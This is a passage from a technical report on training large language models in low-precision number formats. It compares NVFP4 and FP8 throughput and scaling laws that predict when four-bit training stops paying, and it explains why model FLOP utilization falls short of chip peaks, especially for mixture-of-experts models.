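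Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 at that point didn't stop it, so continued four-bit rounding wasn't sustaining it. The earlier four-bit training could still have left the model in a fragile state, which a switch made that late can't rule out. Other warning signs had appeared before the divergence, with activations in the early layers starting to grow at about 7.5 trillion tokens and the busiest expert in one layer receiving about 12 times the average number of tokens by 12 trillion. Nvidia got around the problem by returning to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint, lowering the learning rate from there and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens, earlier than planned.

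### Measured speedups

Nvidia's *Performance Summary Archive* lists training speeds for the same dense models in FP8 and NVFP4. The figures below are in tokens per second per chip and come from version 26.02.01 of Nvidia's software.

| Model and chip | FP8 | NVFP4 | Measured ratio | Ratio of peak rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, GB200 | 4,357 | 4,557 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B, GB300 | 5,243 | 7,002 | 1.34 | 3 |
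| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | 818 | 1,083 | 1.32 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | 1,024 | 1,358 | 1.33 | 3 |

On the 405B model, the GB300 gains no more from NVFP4 than the GB200 does, although its four-bit units have a much larger advantage in the specifications. Most of the remaining time must be going to something other than multiplication.

Owners who switch directly from BF16 gain more. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model on B200s trained 1.59 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, and 1.33 times as fast in FP8. Part of the NVFP4 speedup comes from memory savings, which let each chip process twice as many sequences at a time. *Quartet II* (2026), which proposes a different four-bit recipe, reports a speedup over BF16 of 1.48 for a model of 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 for one of 11 billion,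 because larger models spend more of their time on large multiplications. The speedup for *Dory1.0-4B* was only about 1.2.

As in eight-bit training, faster multiplication doesn't speed up the rest of the training step. *Quartet II* also includes a test on an RTX 5090, a consumer card, where a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained 1.85 times as fast as in BF16. Operations that the four-bit recipe doesn't touch took about 60% of the time. If that share refers to the four-bit run, as the speedup implies, even infinitely fast four-bit multiplication would make training only about 3.1 times as fast as in BF16.

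The safeguards also slow training. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that dropping the Hadamard transforms and moving the last 16 BF16 layers to NVFP4 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput on one GB200 by 21%, not counting weight updates or communication between chips. The paper proposes scale factors with a wider range to keep training stable without those safeguards, but the Blackwell software it tested doesn't support these scale factors.

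Speed figures for MoE models are scarcer. The mid-2026 edition of Nvidia's *Performance Summary* lists DeepSeek-V3 training on Blackwell in MXFP8, an eight-bit block format, but gives no NVFP4 figure. Since MoE models gain little from eight-bit arithmetic, they may not gain much from four-bit arithmetic either.

### Four-bit storage on H100-class chips

Four-bit training widens the gap between old chips and new ones. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast on 512 Blackwell chips as on 512 Hopper chips. Nvidia submitted its first four-bit entries in a later round, and Blackwell's lead grew to as much as 3.2 times, partly because of other software improvements. The H100, a Hopper chip, can't multiply any faster with four-bit numbers because it has to convert them to FP8 or BF16 first.

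It can still store and send numbers in four bits. Zhang and colleagues published a method for this in March 2026, designed for MoE models. It works like this:

1. Before a chip sends activations to the experts, it rounds them to MXFP4 and packs two numbers into each byte. Including scale factors, this takes 0.53 bytes per number, compared with 1.03 in FP8.
2. The receiving chip converts the numbers directly to FP8. It merges four blocks of 32 into one block of 128 by adjusting the exponents, without going through BF16.
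3. The experts do all their multiplications in FP8.
4. The chip keeps the four-bit copy of the activations for the backward pass, then converts and transposes it in one operation when it needs the weight gradients.

Gradients travel between chips in FP8, because converting them to four bits and back took longer than the smaller messages saved.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 design using 256 Hopper GPUs. The table shows tokens per second per chip and the share of each chip's 80 gigabytes of memory in use.

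| What the program recomputes to save memory | BF16 | FP8 | FP8 with MXFP4 storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, normalization and experts | 1,122 (68%) | 1,157 (74%) | 1,156 (59%) |
| Attention, normalization and ordinary feed-forward layers | out of memory | out of memory | 1,248 (61%) |
| One projection in attention | out of memory | out of memory | 1,302 (70%) |

Four-bit storage did not make training faster when the amount of recomputation stayed the same. It cut peak memory use by 11.8 gigabytes, which is 20% of what the FP8 run used. Zhang and colleagues report the saving as 14.8%, which is its share of the chip's whole memory. The speedup came from using the freed memory to keep intermediate results instead of recomputing them, which raised throughput by 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second. That is about 9% faster than the same lab's FP8 version with fewer conversions,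 which had reached 1,193 on the same design.

Owners whose models already fit comfortably in memory should expect no speedup from the four-bit method. On a 236-billion-parameter model, the best four-bit result was 1,723 tokens per second, while FP8 reached 1,831 and BF16 1,839. The H200 has more memory than the chips in this test, so its owners may be able to cut recomputation without the method. The evidence on quality is thin. After 160 billion tokens of training, a 16-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.61% higher than with BF16, about twice the gap for FP8.

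### DeepSeek-V4's four-bit experts

DeepSeek also trained with MXFP4, but did so to make the finished model cheaper to run. Its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek lists the base version, produced by the main training run, as a mix of FP8 and higher precision. Only the final version has four-bit expert weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using quantization-aware training to introduce four-bit weights during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In this method, a model trains with the rounding errors it will have in use. At each step, the program rounds the 32-bit expert weights to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8 and multiplies in FP8 as usual. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing, because E4M3 has two more exponent bits than E2M1, enough to absorb the differences between neighbouring scale factors in DeepSeek's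 weights. The backward pass applies the gradients to the 32-bit weights as if no rounding had happened. Over many steps, training settles on weights that still work well after rounding.

The multiplications in a training step are still done in FP8, so they run no faster than before. The savings come when the model generates text, both for users and during reinforcement learning, which requires large numbers of practice answers. DeepSeek then uses the four-bit weights directly, so the chips read about half as much expert weight data from memory as they would in FP8.

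## When lower precision stops paying

Rounding to fewer bits speeds up training but raises the loss slightly. An owner can measure both effects by repeating a run in another format, but the largest runs are too expensive to repeat. Researchers therefore fit scaling laws to small runs and extrapolate. These laws differ on whether the increase in loss shrinks, stays the same or grows as training gets bigger, so they lead to different choices of precision for large runs.

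### What a loss gap costs

To compare the two effects, both have to be in the same unit. Suppose that near the budget in question, loss falls in proportion to C^(−s), where C is compute and s is the local slope. A run whose loss is too high by a fraction g then needs this much more compute to catch up:

compute multiplier = (1 + g)^(1/s)

With s = 0.05, closing a gap of 0.3% takes 1.003²⁰ times as much compute, or about 6% more. If the lower precision made training 30% faster, it was well worth using.

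The answer depends heavily on the slope of the loss curve. The curve flattens as a run approaches E, the irreducible part of the loss, so each further reduction of a tenth of a percent takes more compute.

| Loss gap | Extra compute if s = 0.05 | s = 0.02 | s = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 6% | 16% | 35% |
| 0.8% | 17% | 49% | 122% |
| 1.5% | 35% | 111% | 343% |

### Fewer effective parameters

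Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat low precision as a loss of model size. They trained 465 models and fitted this law:

loss = E + A/(N_eff)^α + B/D^β, with N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/k))³

P is the number of bits, and the new constant k measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The other symbols, including N for parameters and D for training tokens, come from the ordinary scaling law. The bracket is close to 1 at 16 bits and shrinks quickly at low precision. It appears three times because weights, activations and the stored attention values each lose precision, and Kumar and colleagues found that the three effects multiply.

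They assume that compute cost is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits halves the cost. Reaching a given N_eff on a given D then costs an amount proportional to

N_eff × D × P/(1 − e^(−P/k))³

Only the last fraction depends on P, and the budget doesn't appear in it. Whatever the size of the run, the best precision is the P that makes this fraction smallest. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits. They also warn that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Setting k to 4 roughly reproduces both results:

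| Bits | Share of parameters that count | Compute for the same loss (16 bits = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.94 |

If a developer fixes the model size in advance, the best precision rises roughly with the logarithm of tokens per parameter, because extra bits are then the only way to make the model effectively larger.

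The law's fitted numbers are less certain than its form. Kumar and colleagues fitted it to integer formats, using models of 30 to 220 million parameters and rounding only in the forward pass. When they tested it on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters trained in floating point, the best precision was again near 7 or 8 bits, but at 4 bits the integer fit began to deviate from the results. A floating-point format loses less at the same bit width. The four-bit recipes that Nvidia and others developed later also lose the equivalent of far less than three quarters of a model's parameters.

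### Fewer effective tokens

Rounding in the backward pass doesn't limit what a model can represent, but it makes each update less accurate. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, account for this as a loss of data:

loss = E + (A/(eff_N × N)^α + B/(eff_D × D)^β)^γ

eff_N is the share of parameters that remain effective after rounding in the forward pass, and eff_D is the share of tokens that remain effective after rounding in the backward pass. The outer exponent γ lets the effects of limited parameters and limited data interact. Castro and colleagues found eff_N = 0.64 and eff_D = 0.94 for their own MXFP4 method, treating eight-bit training as lossless.

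These two numbers determine how much faster four-bit training must be than eight-bit training to break even. If it is r times as fast, a run can use r times the product N × D in the same time, but only 0.64 × 0.94, or 60%, of that product is effective. Four bits are therefore better if r is above 1.66. Castro and colleagues assume that r is 2, which gives a gain of 20%. They measured values of up to about 1.8 on single transformer blocks on an RTX 5090.

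The case for four bits gets stronger if the owner also has to serve the model. At twice the speed, a four-bit model can have twice the parameters and take the same time per forward pass. It then has 1.28 times the effective parameters of the eight-bit model and 0.94 times the effective data. This helps a small model trained on a great deal of text, because such a model has too few parameters for its data. According to Castro and colleagues, four bits would have been the better choice for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two widely used open model families.

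Whole training runs rarely reach such speeds. In Nvidia's published figures for dense models, NVFP4 was only 1.05 to 1.34 times as fast as FP8, which is too small a gain to justify Quartet's loss of quality. Nvidia's recipe loses less quality because it uses a finer format and keeps some layers in 16 bits, so it needs a smaller speedup to break even. Castro and colleagues fitted their two factors to models of 30 million parameters, so 1.66 is only a rough guide, even for their own method.

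### Errors that scale doesn't remove

In both laws a bigger model or more text can always make up for rounding, and the best precision is the same at every budget if the developer can choose N and D freely. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from Tencent and three universities, breaks with this. It adds a penalty to the ordinary scaling law:

penalty = (D^β/N^α) × log₂(b) / (c × (x + 0.5)^3.19 × (m + 0.5)^2.95)

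Here b is the number of values that share a scale factor, x and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and c is a constant. The penalty grows with the amount of training data, possibly because a model that stores more knowledge in each parameter loses more accuracy from rounding. The best precision therefore rises slowly with the compute budget, from about 4 bits at 10²¹ FLOP to 8 bits at 10³¹ FLOP.

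Past a certain amount of data, the penalty grows faster than the rest of the loss falls, and further training makes the model worse. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches that point at 27 trillion tokens in E4M3 and at 0.4 trillion in E2M1. This prediction doesn't fit Nvidia's result well. For a 12-billion-parameter model with NVFP4's blocks of 16, the formula gives a limit of about 1.2 trillion tokens, but the model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* trained on 10 trillion and stayed close to its FP8 counterpart. The difference may be because the Tencent experiments used plain rounding, without Nvidia's safeguards.

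Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, propose a penalty that neither grows nor shrinks:

loss = E + (A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b

The factors ρ_N and ρ_D serve the same purpose as Quartet's eff_N and eff_D. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, are the errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes that remain however large the model and dataset become.

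A toy example from the paper shows how an error in the forward pass can persist. A weight has an ideal value of 0.25, but the format holds only whole numbers. While the weight rounds to 0, each training step raises its precise copy slightly. Once the copy reaches 0.5, the weight rounds to 1. The error is now three times as large and in the other direction, so the next step pushes the copy down three times as far, and then it starts rising again. The weight spends a quarter of its time at 1, however small the steps are. Its average squared error is 3/16, compared with 1/16 if it stayed at 0. In the backward pass, errors persist because of bias. If rounding shifts the gradients in the same direction at every step, more steps don't average the shift away.

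Kim and colleagues trained models based on the open Qwen3 design with 280, 430, 640 and 910 million parameters. They combined three forward formats with five backward ones, at seven token budgets for the three smaller models and four for the largest, which makes 375 runs. The longest used 35.8 billion tokens, though the 910-million-parameter model stopped at 29.9 billion. They then fitted the law to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the largest:

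| Fitted term | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ_N (parameters that count) | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| ρ_D (tokens that count) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ε_f (lasting forward error) | 0.0021 | 0.0151 |
| ε_b (lasting backward error) | 0.0004 | 0.0076 |

The NVFP4 column uses their best backward method. Across this grid and 84 runs from the Quartet project, the law's squared prediction error on held-out runs was 1.6 to 11 times smaller than Quartet's. The two laws also divide the damage differently. For MXFP4, 64% of parameters count under Castro and colleagues' law, while 77 to 80% count under Kim and colleagues' law, which adds a lasting forward error of 0.034 to 0.040. The evidence for the lasting forward error, ε_f, is much stronger than the evidence for ε_b. Removing ε_f from the law tripled its average prediction error, while removing ε_b raised it by only about 9%.

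### When to go back to eight bits

Kim and colleagues used the law to find the best precision for each compute budget, assuming that NVFP4 runs 3 times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 1.8 times as fast. They measure budgets in BF16-equivalent FLOP, so three NVFP4 operations count as one BF16 operation. The forward pass should return to eight bits at a budget of around 10²⁰ FLOP, and both passes should use eight bits by around 5 × 10²² FLOP.

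Their fitted constants explain these numbers. The reducible loss is the part of the loss that still depends on N and D. Running the forward pass in four bits instead of eight saves 18% of a run's computing time. After accounting for the lost parameters, that saving allows enough extra training to cut the reducible loss by about 3.2%, but the lower precision adds a lasting error of 0.013. The change is worthwhile as long as the reducible loss is above roughly 0.41, which it is up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. Moving the backward pass to four bits saves more, since that pass does two thirds of the arithmetic. It cuts the reducible loss by about 7%, adds a lasting error of 0.007, and remains worthwhile until the reducible loss falls to about 0.10, near 5 × 10²² FLOP.

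An owner with Blackwell chips who can use higher precision in only one pass should therefore use it in the forward pass. Results from Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model support this choice, since most of its loss gap came from forward rounding. If the backward pass mixes formats, the eight-bit blocks should be at the two ends of the network. Keeping half of the blocks in eight bits leaves 33% of the full backward penalty if those blocks are at the ends and 71% if they are in the middle.

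The assumed speeds cover only the multiplications, so they overstate the speedup from four bits. This calculation treats NVFP4 as 1.67 times as fast as MXFP8, but the measured ratio is about 1.33 in most of Nvidia's figures for whole runs. If both passes switch together, the same arithmetic puts the switch at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP with a ratio of 1.67 and at a few times 10²⁰ FLOP with a ratio of 1.33.

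The best precision may rise even if rounding leaves no lasting error. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang and Mahoney, 2026) mathematically analyses a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer learns. It assumes stochastic rounding, which is right on average, and takes the average of the parameters over training as the final model. The model's error can then fall to zero at fixed precision if width and training time grow together, but it falls more slowly than in exact arithmetic. For the data simulated in the paper, error shrinks with compute C as C^(−1/6) in exact arithmetic and as C^(−1/8) when both the forward and backward passes round, so halving the error takes 64 times the compute in exact arithmetic and 256 times with rounding. To keep up with exact arithmetic, the backward pass needs about one more mantissa bit for every 16-fold increase in width.

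This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings, because their forward pass rounds to the nearest value and so can get stuck as in the toy example. In both accounts, any fixed number of bits eventually falls behind.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra as a test

Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Dividing by three, to allow for a threefold speedup over BF16, gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ BF16-equivalent FLOP. That is still more than 40 times the point at which Kim and colleagues would return both the forward and backward passes to eight bits. Nvidia nevertheless trained most of the network in the four-bit NVFP4 format, and in comparisons with short BF16 runs it found a loss gap of about 0.3% at both 5 and 10 trillion tokens.

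The lasting errors for NVFP4 add up to 0.023, or about 0.9% of the lowest loss possible under the law. The measured gap is a third of that, but this may not count against the law. The law's figure is for a network with every block in four bits, while some of Ultra's layers were in higher precision. The true gap is also probably larger than the gap measured with the short BF16 runs.

The steady gap doesn't confirm the law either. Under Kumar and colleagues' law, a model of fixed size loses a fixed share of its parameters however long it trains, so the gap would stay about the same from 5 trillion tokens to 10 trillion. A constant error would have the same effect. Distinguishing the two requires models of different sizes, because the penalty from lost parameters shrinks as models grow, while a constant error doesn't.

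Comparisons across model sizes tend to suggest that the penalty shrinks as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters, below 0.6% for one with 8 billion, and below 0.4% for Ultra. These models differ in more than size, though, and Ultra's figure comes from the short BF16 runs. For *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each with an improved recipe. The gap was about 0.8% for a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters and about 1.2% for a dense model with 8 billion, so a model's design can affect the gap more than its size does.

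Even knowing the gap precisely wouldn't settle whether four bits were the right choice, because the compute needed to make up the gap depends on the slope. If four bits made the run 1.33 times as fast as eight, a 0.3% gap would cancel the gain at a slope of about 0.01. Nvidia has published no such speed ratio for a large mixture of experts. Kim and colleagues' constants imply a slope of about 0.04 at 10²⁰ FLOP, where making up a 0.3% gap would take little extra compute. Extended to Ultra's scale, they imply a slope of about 0.003, where making up the same gap would take more than twice the compute. The constants in the Tencent law imply a slope of about 0.011, which is close to break-even.

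None of these slopes is very reliable when extrapolated this far. Kim and colleagues' largest run used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and their smallest about an eighth of that. The forward switch at 10²⁰ is inside this range, but the switch of both passes is at 300 times the compute of the largest run, and Ultra is at 40,000 times. Some problems also appear only in long runs, and Kim and colleagues stopped at 36 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of four-bit recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 diverged after 300 billion.

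Benchmarks can't easily supply the missing evidence. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes switching a smaller model in the same family as Ultra to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but test scores did not. The higher loss before the switch may be harmless, or the tests may be too noisy to detect its effect. When Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same training three times, the final training loss varied by less than 0.1%, while scores on MMLU-Pro varied by 6% for one model and 10% for the other.

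The evidence supports at most the general claim that larger budgets favour more bits. The exact budgets at which to switch could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If the law is roughly right, owners of H100-class chips lose less from lacking four-bit support than the specifications suggest, because eight bits would be the better choice for the largest training runs even on chips that offer four.

### Below four bits

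The case against training with fewer than four bits is stronger, because the possible speedup is much smaller. Going from eight bits to four can at most double the speed of multiplication, while going from four to three can raise it by at most a third. That gain would also require a chip with three-bit units, and Blackwell's narrowest floating-point format has four bits.

Meanwhile the damage grows quickly. A three-bit format has to give up one of E2M1's two exponent bits or its only mantissa bit. In the Tencent law, losing an exponent bit multiplies the rounding penalty by about 5, and losing the mantissa bit multiplies it by about 26. If a four-bit run has a loss gap of only 0.3%, losing an exponent bit raises it to 1.5%. Making up the difference takes 27% more compute than the four-bit run at the generous slope of 0.05, which cancels most of the best possible speedup. At a slope of 0.02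 it takes 81% more, so three bits would be slower overall. In Kumar and colleagues' law, as in the table above, three-bit training is already less efficient than sixteen-bit training.

This floor may drop, since better rounding methods have already made four bits work much better than the early fits implied and might do the same for three. Still, an owner who has reached four bits shouldn't plan on another large gain in training speed from narrower numbers.

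Weights kept in fewer bits only to save memory are a separate matter, since the chip can convert them to a wider format before multiplying. But they have a scaling law too. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model's weights adds a loss of

C_T × (D^a/N^b) × e^(−P/q)

where C_T, a, b and q are fitted constants and P is now the number of bits per stored weight. The damage grows exponentially as bits are removed. It also grows with training data and shrinks with model size, so a small model trained on a great deal of text suffers most. Past some point, more training makes the rounded model worse even though the original keeps improving. Models that trained in low precision lose less, because their weights have already adapted to rounding.

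## How much of a chip's peak a training run uses

The best BF16 runs of dense models on H100s leave nearly half of the chips' peak rate unused, and large production runs have left more unused. Recovering part of that loss gets more training from the same chips without lowering numerical precision.

### Counting useful operations

MFU follows from the measured training speed:

MFU = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token / peak rate per chip

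For example, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 1,024 H100s at 311 tokens per second per chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per token | 6 × 405 × 10⁹ | 2.43 × 10¹² |
| FLOP/s per chip | 311 × 2.43 × 10¹² | 756 × 10¹² |
| MFU against the FP8 peak | 756 / 1,979 | 38% |

Nvidia's own figure is 784 TFLOP/s, or 40%, because it also counts the part of attention that the 6ND rule leaves out.

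Some authors measure utilization against the BF16 peak for every number format, which makes speeds easy to compare. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does this for four-bit runs and warns that the result isn't the share of the four-bit units in use. The result can exceed 100%. For example, Nvidia's NVFP4 run of Llama 3 70B reached 3,147 TFLOP/s on GB300s, whose BF16 peak is at most 2,500 TFLOP/s.

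MFU also depends on which computation counts as useful work. *Innata-0* (2026) reports two figures for one text-to-video training run, both relative to the H100's BF16 peak. MFU is 25% counting only the main model and 31% counting also the frozen encoder that has to process every video.

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) is similar to MFU but also counts the operations a program repeats to save memory, so it can rise while training gets slower. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the training software of Ai2, a non-profit research institute. In a test on four B300s, repeating the forward pass of every block reduced peak memory by 25% and throughput by 21%. MFU falls by the same 21%, but repeating the forward pass adds about a third to the operations, so HFU would rise by about 5% (4/3 × 0.79 = 1.05).

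The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is the share of time the chip is running any program. A chip that spends a whole second copying numbers shows 100%. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, this figure can stay high while MFU drops if memory speed limits the work.

### Where the rest of the peak goes

Normalization and similar steps are memory-bound. They do only a few operations on each number they read, so the matrix units sit idle while the chip moves data. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

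The usual remedy is to fuse kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. A fused kernel does several steps on each batch of numbers before writing the results back to memory. In Nvidia's GPT-3 175B benchmark on 128 H100s, MFU in BF16 rose from 34% to 54% during 2024. Patel and Nishball credit software changes, including better fused kernels and communication code that occupies less of the chip.

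One badly chosen kernel can delay other work on the chip. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a normalization kernel that took up so many of the chip's processors that communication couldn't run alongside it. Replacing the kernel cut the time per training step by 10%.

**Communication between chips.** Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips have to exchange partial results, gradients and, in a mixture of experts, tokens. Fast links called NVLink connect the eight H100s in a server, but the links between servers have only about a tenth of the bandwidth. Nvidia spreads DeepSeek-V3's experts over 64 H100s in eight servers, and exchanging tokens with standard software would take nearly half of each training step.

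Nvidia's first remedy is DeepEP, a program that exchanges tokens faster. The second is overlap, in which the chip exchanges some tokens while it computes on others. Overlap needs extra memory, and Nvidia had room for it on 80-gigabyte H100s only because FP8 had shrunk the stored activations. FP8 can therefore help an MoE run even if the run gains little from faster multiplication.

Overlap also slows multiplication, because communication and multiplication share the same chip. Tao and colleagues found that expert multiplications ran 23–27% slower alongside a token exchange. In the best setting, running the two together still took 22–25% less time than running one after the other. But overlap also meant splitting each large multiplication into several smaller ones. With a different exchange program, the overlapped version was slower at every setting they tried, and they left the method out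 of their training recipe.

**Pipeline bubbles.** A common way to divide a model is by layers, so that each group of chips holds one stage and passes its results to the next. The last stage has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. A training step therefore splits its batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p equal stages and m microbatches,

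idle share of a step = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

Eight stages and 16 microbatches leave the chips idle 30% of the time. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 405B run has eight stages and 192 microbatches, which cuts the idle time to 3.5%. It also gives each group of chips eight thin slices of the network instead of one thick one, so work reaches the last group sooner. By the same reasoning, this cuts the idle time to less than 0.5%, but the chips must send more messages. An owner who adds chips without enlarging the batch loses some of these gains, because each pipeline then gets fewer microbatches.

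**Uneven expert loads.** In an MoE layer, chips with little to do wait for the one that holds the busiest experts. Tao and colleagues compared random routing, which spreads tokens almost evenly, with routing that the model learns. Learned routing was about 1% slower for a small model with all its experts on every chip, and about 9% slower for a larger one with its experts spread over eight chips. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but in one of Ai2's runs the penalty fell while the imbalance grew. Nvidia's MoE benchmarks force equal loads, so their results don't include this slowdown.

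**Matrices that don't fit the tiles.** To multiply matrices, a GPU cuts the table of results into tiles and works through them in waves, with each group of arithmetic units computing one tile per wave. *PACER* (2026) gives the example of a multiplication that needs 23.5 waves. Half the chip idles during the 24th wave, which wastes about 2% of the chip's capacity over the whole multiplication. A small multiplication that needs 1.5 waves takes as long as one that needs 2, and wastes 25%.

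This and other fixed overheads reduce MFU most in small models. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports on five dense models trained on four H100s. Measured against the BF16 peak, MFU was 12% at 160 million parameters and about 51% at 1.5 to 3.2 billion.

Owners can choose model dimensions that divide evenly into tiles, process more tokens at a time, and avoid splitting layers into slices that are too narrow. In the GPT-3 benchmark, Patel and Nishball found that splitting each layer over four chips worked better than splitting it over all eight in a server, because the slices are twice as wide. For MoE models, a grouped multiplication handles all of a chip's experts in one operation, without padding the experts' batches to the same size.

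**Clocks and power limits.** A chip that reaches its power limit slows its clock. When Tao and colleagues ran very large expert multiplications continuously on B300s, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s. The numbers in the tables can also affect speed. A dense multiplication took 21% less time when one table held only zeros, so a benchmark that uses zeros may overstate the chip's speed. Lower power use is a plausible reason, but the test didn't record power or clocks.

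Chips also set their clock speeds independently, so identical multiplications finish at different times and the fast chips wait for the slow ones. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that fixing four A100s, the generation before Hopper, at the same clock speed reduced the waiting but didn't eliminate it. The lowest clock speeds reduced it most but slowed training by up to 14%. An owner probably can't recover much of the time lost to waiting.

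### Levels that real runs report

For years, training runs for large dense models normally used 40–50% of the chips' peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 46% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 6,144 TPUs in 2022. Meta reached 41% in 2024 with Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and 38% in a later stage with texts of 131,072 tokens, which need more communication between chips. Both companies measured against the BF16 peak.

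Most of the large models that developers now describe in detail are mixtures of experts (MoE). The table below compares recent MoE figures with Nvidia's dense run. Its figures for B300s and GB300s are based on a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, the value that both Reflection and Ai2 use, and an FP8 peak of twice that.

| Run and format | Chips | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU, peak of the format used | MFU, BF16 peak |
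| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense), FP8 | 1,024 H100s | 784 | 40% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 1,024 H100s | 368 | 19% | 37% |
| Qwen3 235B, BF16 | 256 H100s | 320 | 32% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3, BF16 | 256 GB300s | 961 | 43% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | 256 GB300s | 1,635 | 36% | 73% |
| Ai2, 296 billion parameters, BF16 | 512 B300s | 768 | 34% | 34% |
| Ai2, 1.2 trillion parameters, MXFP8 | 512 B300s | 858 | 19% | 38% |
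| Beam pretraining, BF16 | 6,144 GB300s | about 470 | 21% | 21% |

Only Beam's figure describes a full production run. The rows for Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 are Nvidia benchmarks, the newest from the August 2026 version of Nvidia's software. Ai2's rows give the best rates it observed, with random routing.

Beam's MFU is about half of what Nvidia gets in BF16 on the same type of chip. The models differ, so poor tuning may not explain the whole gap. The number of chips alone doesn't seem to explain it. Nvidia reports that DeepSeek-V3 kept 98.5% of its speed per chip when the number of GB300s rose from 256 to 1,024, though Beam used six times as many.

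Beam's average drops to 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. In later training on longer texts, it was 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Reflection's count leaves out attention's own operations, which made up only about 2% of the total in pretraining. Their share grows with context length, so the 7.7% figure understates how much work the chips did.

The Qwen3 row shows that, for this model, tuning the software increased training speed more than halving the number of bits. The run used BF16, a 16-bit format, but was a third faster than Nvidia's run of the same model on the same number of H100s, which used the 8-bit FP8 format and a different set of optimizations.

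### Why mixtures of experts score lower

An MoE does little arithmetic for each parameter it stores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores about 18 parameters for every one that a given token uses. In each training step, the chips still have to add up gradients for all the stored parameters and update them, including those that few tokens reached. MFU counts only the work on active parameters, so the time spent on this other work lowers MFU.

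An MoE's useful work is also harder to do efficiently. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so its multiplications are small. Choosing experts and rearranging tokens add about 9% to a layer's running time, even after Nvidia's optimizations. An MoE also launches more kernels for the same number of FLOP, and if the server's CPU can't launch them fast enough, the GPU sits idle between kernels. Nvidia reduces this delay by recording sequences of kernels and replaying each sequence as a unit. Launch delays were the main limit when training DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, while communication was the main limit on H100s.

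Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can use a much smaller share of a chip's peak than dense models. In Nvidia's H100 benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B, an open MoE model from OpenAI, reaches 163 TFLOP/s in BF16, a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 16%, compared with 54% for dense models.

A lower MFU doesn't make an MoE a bad use of the chips. Tao and colleagues compare the chip-hours that each design needs to reach the same quality:

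chip-hours of MoE / chip-hours of dense = (FLOP of MoE / FLOP of dense) × (speed of dense / speed of MoE)

Suppose an MoE model needs a third of the FLOP that a dense model does, and runs at 32% MFU while the dense model runs at 54%. The MoE then needs 1/3 × 54/32, or 0.56, times as many chip-hours, so it saves 67% of the FLOP but only 44% of the chip-hours.

### Waiting for answers in reinforcement learning

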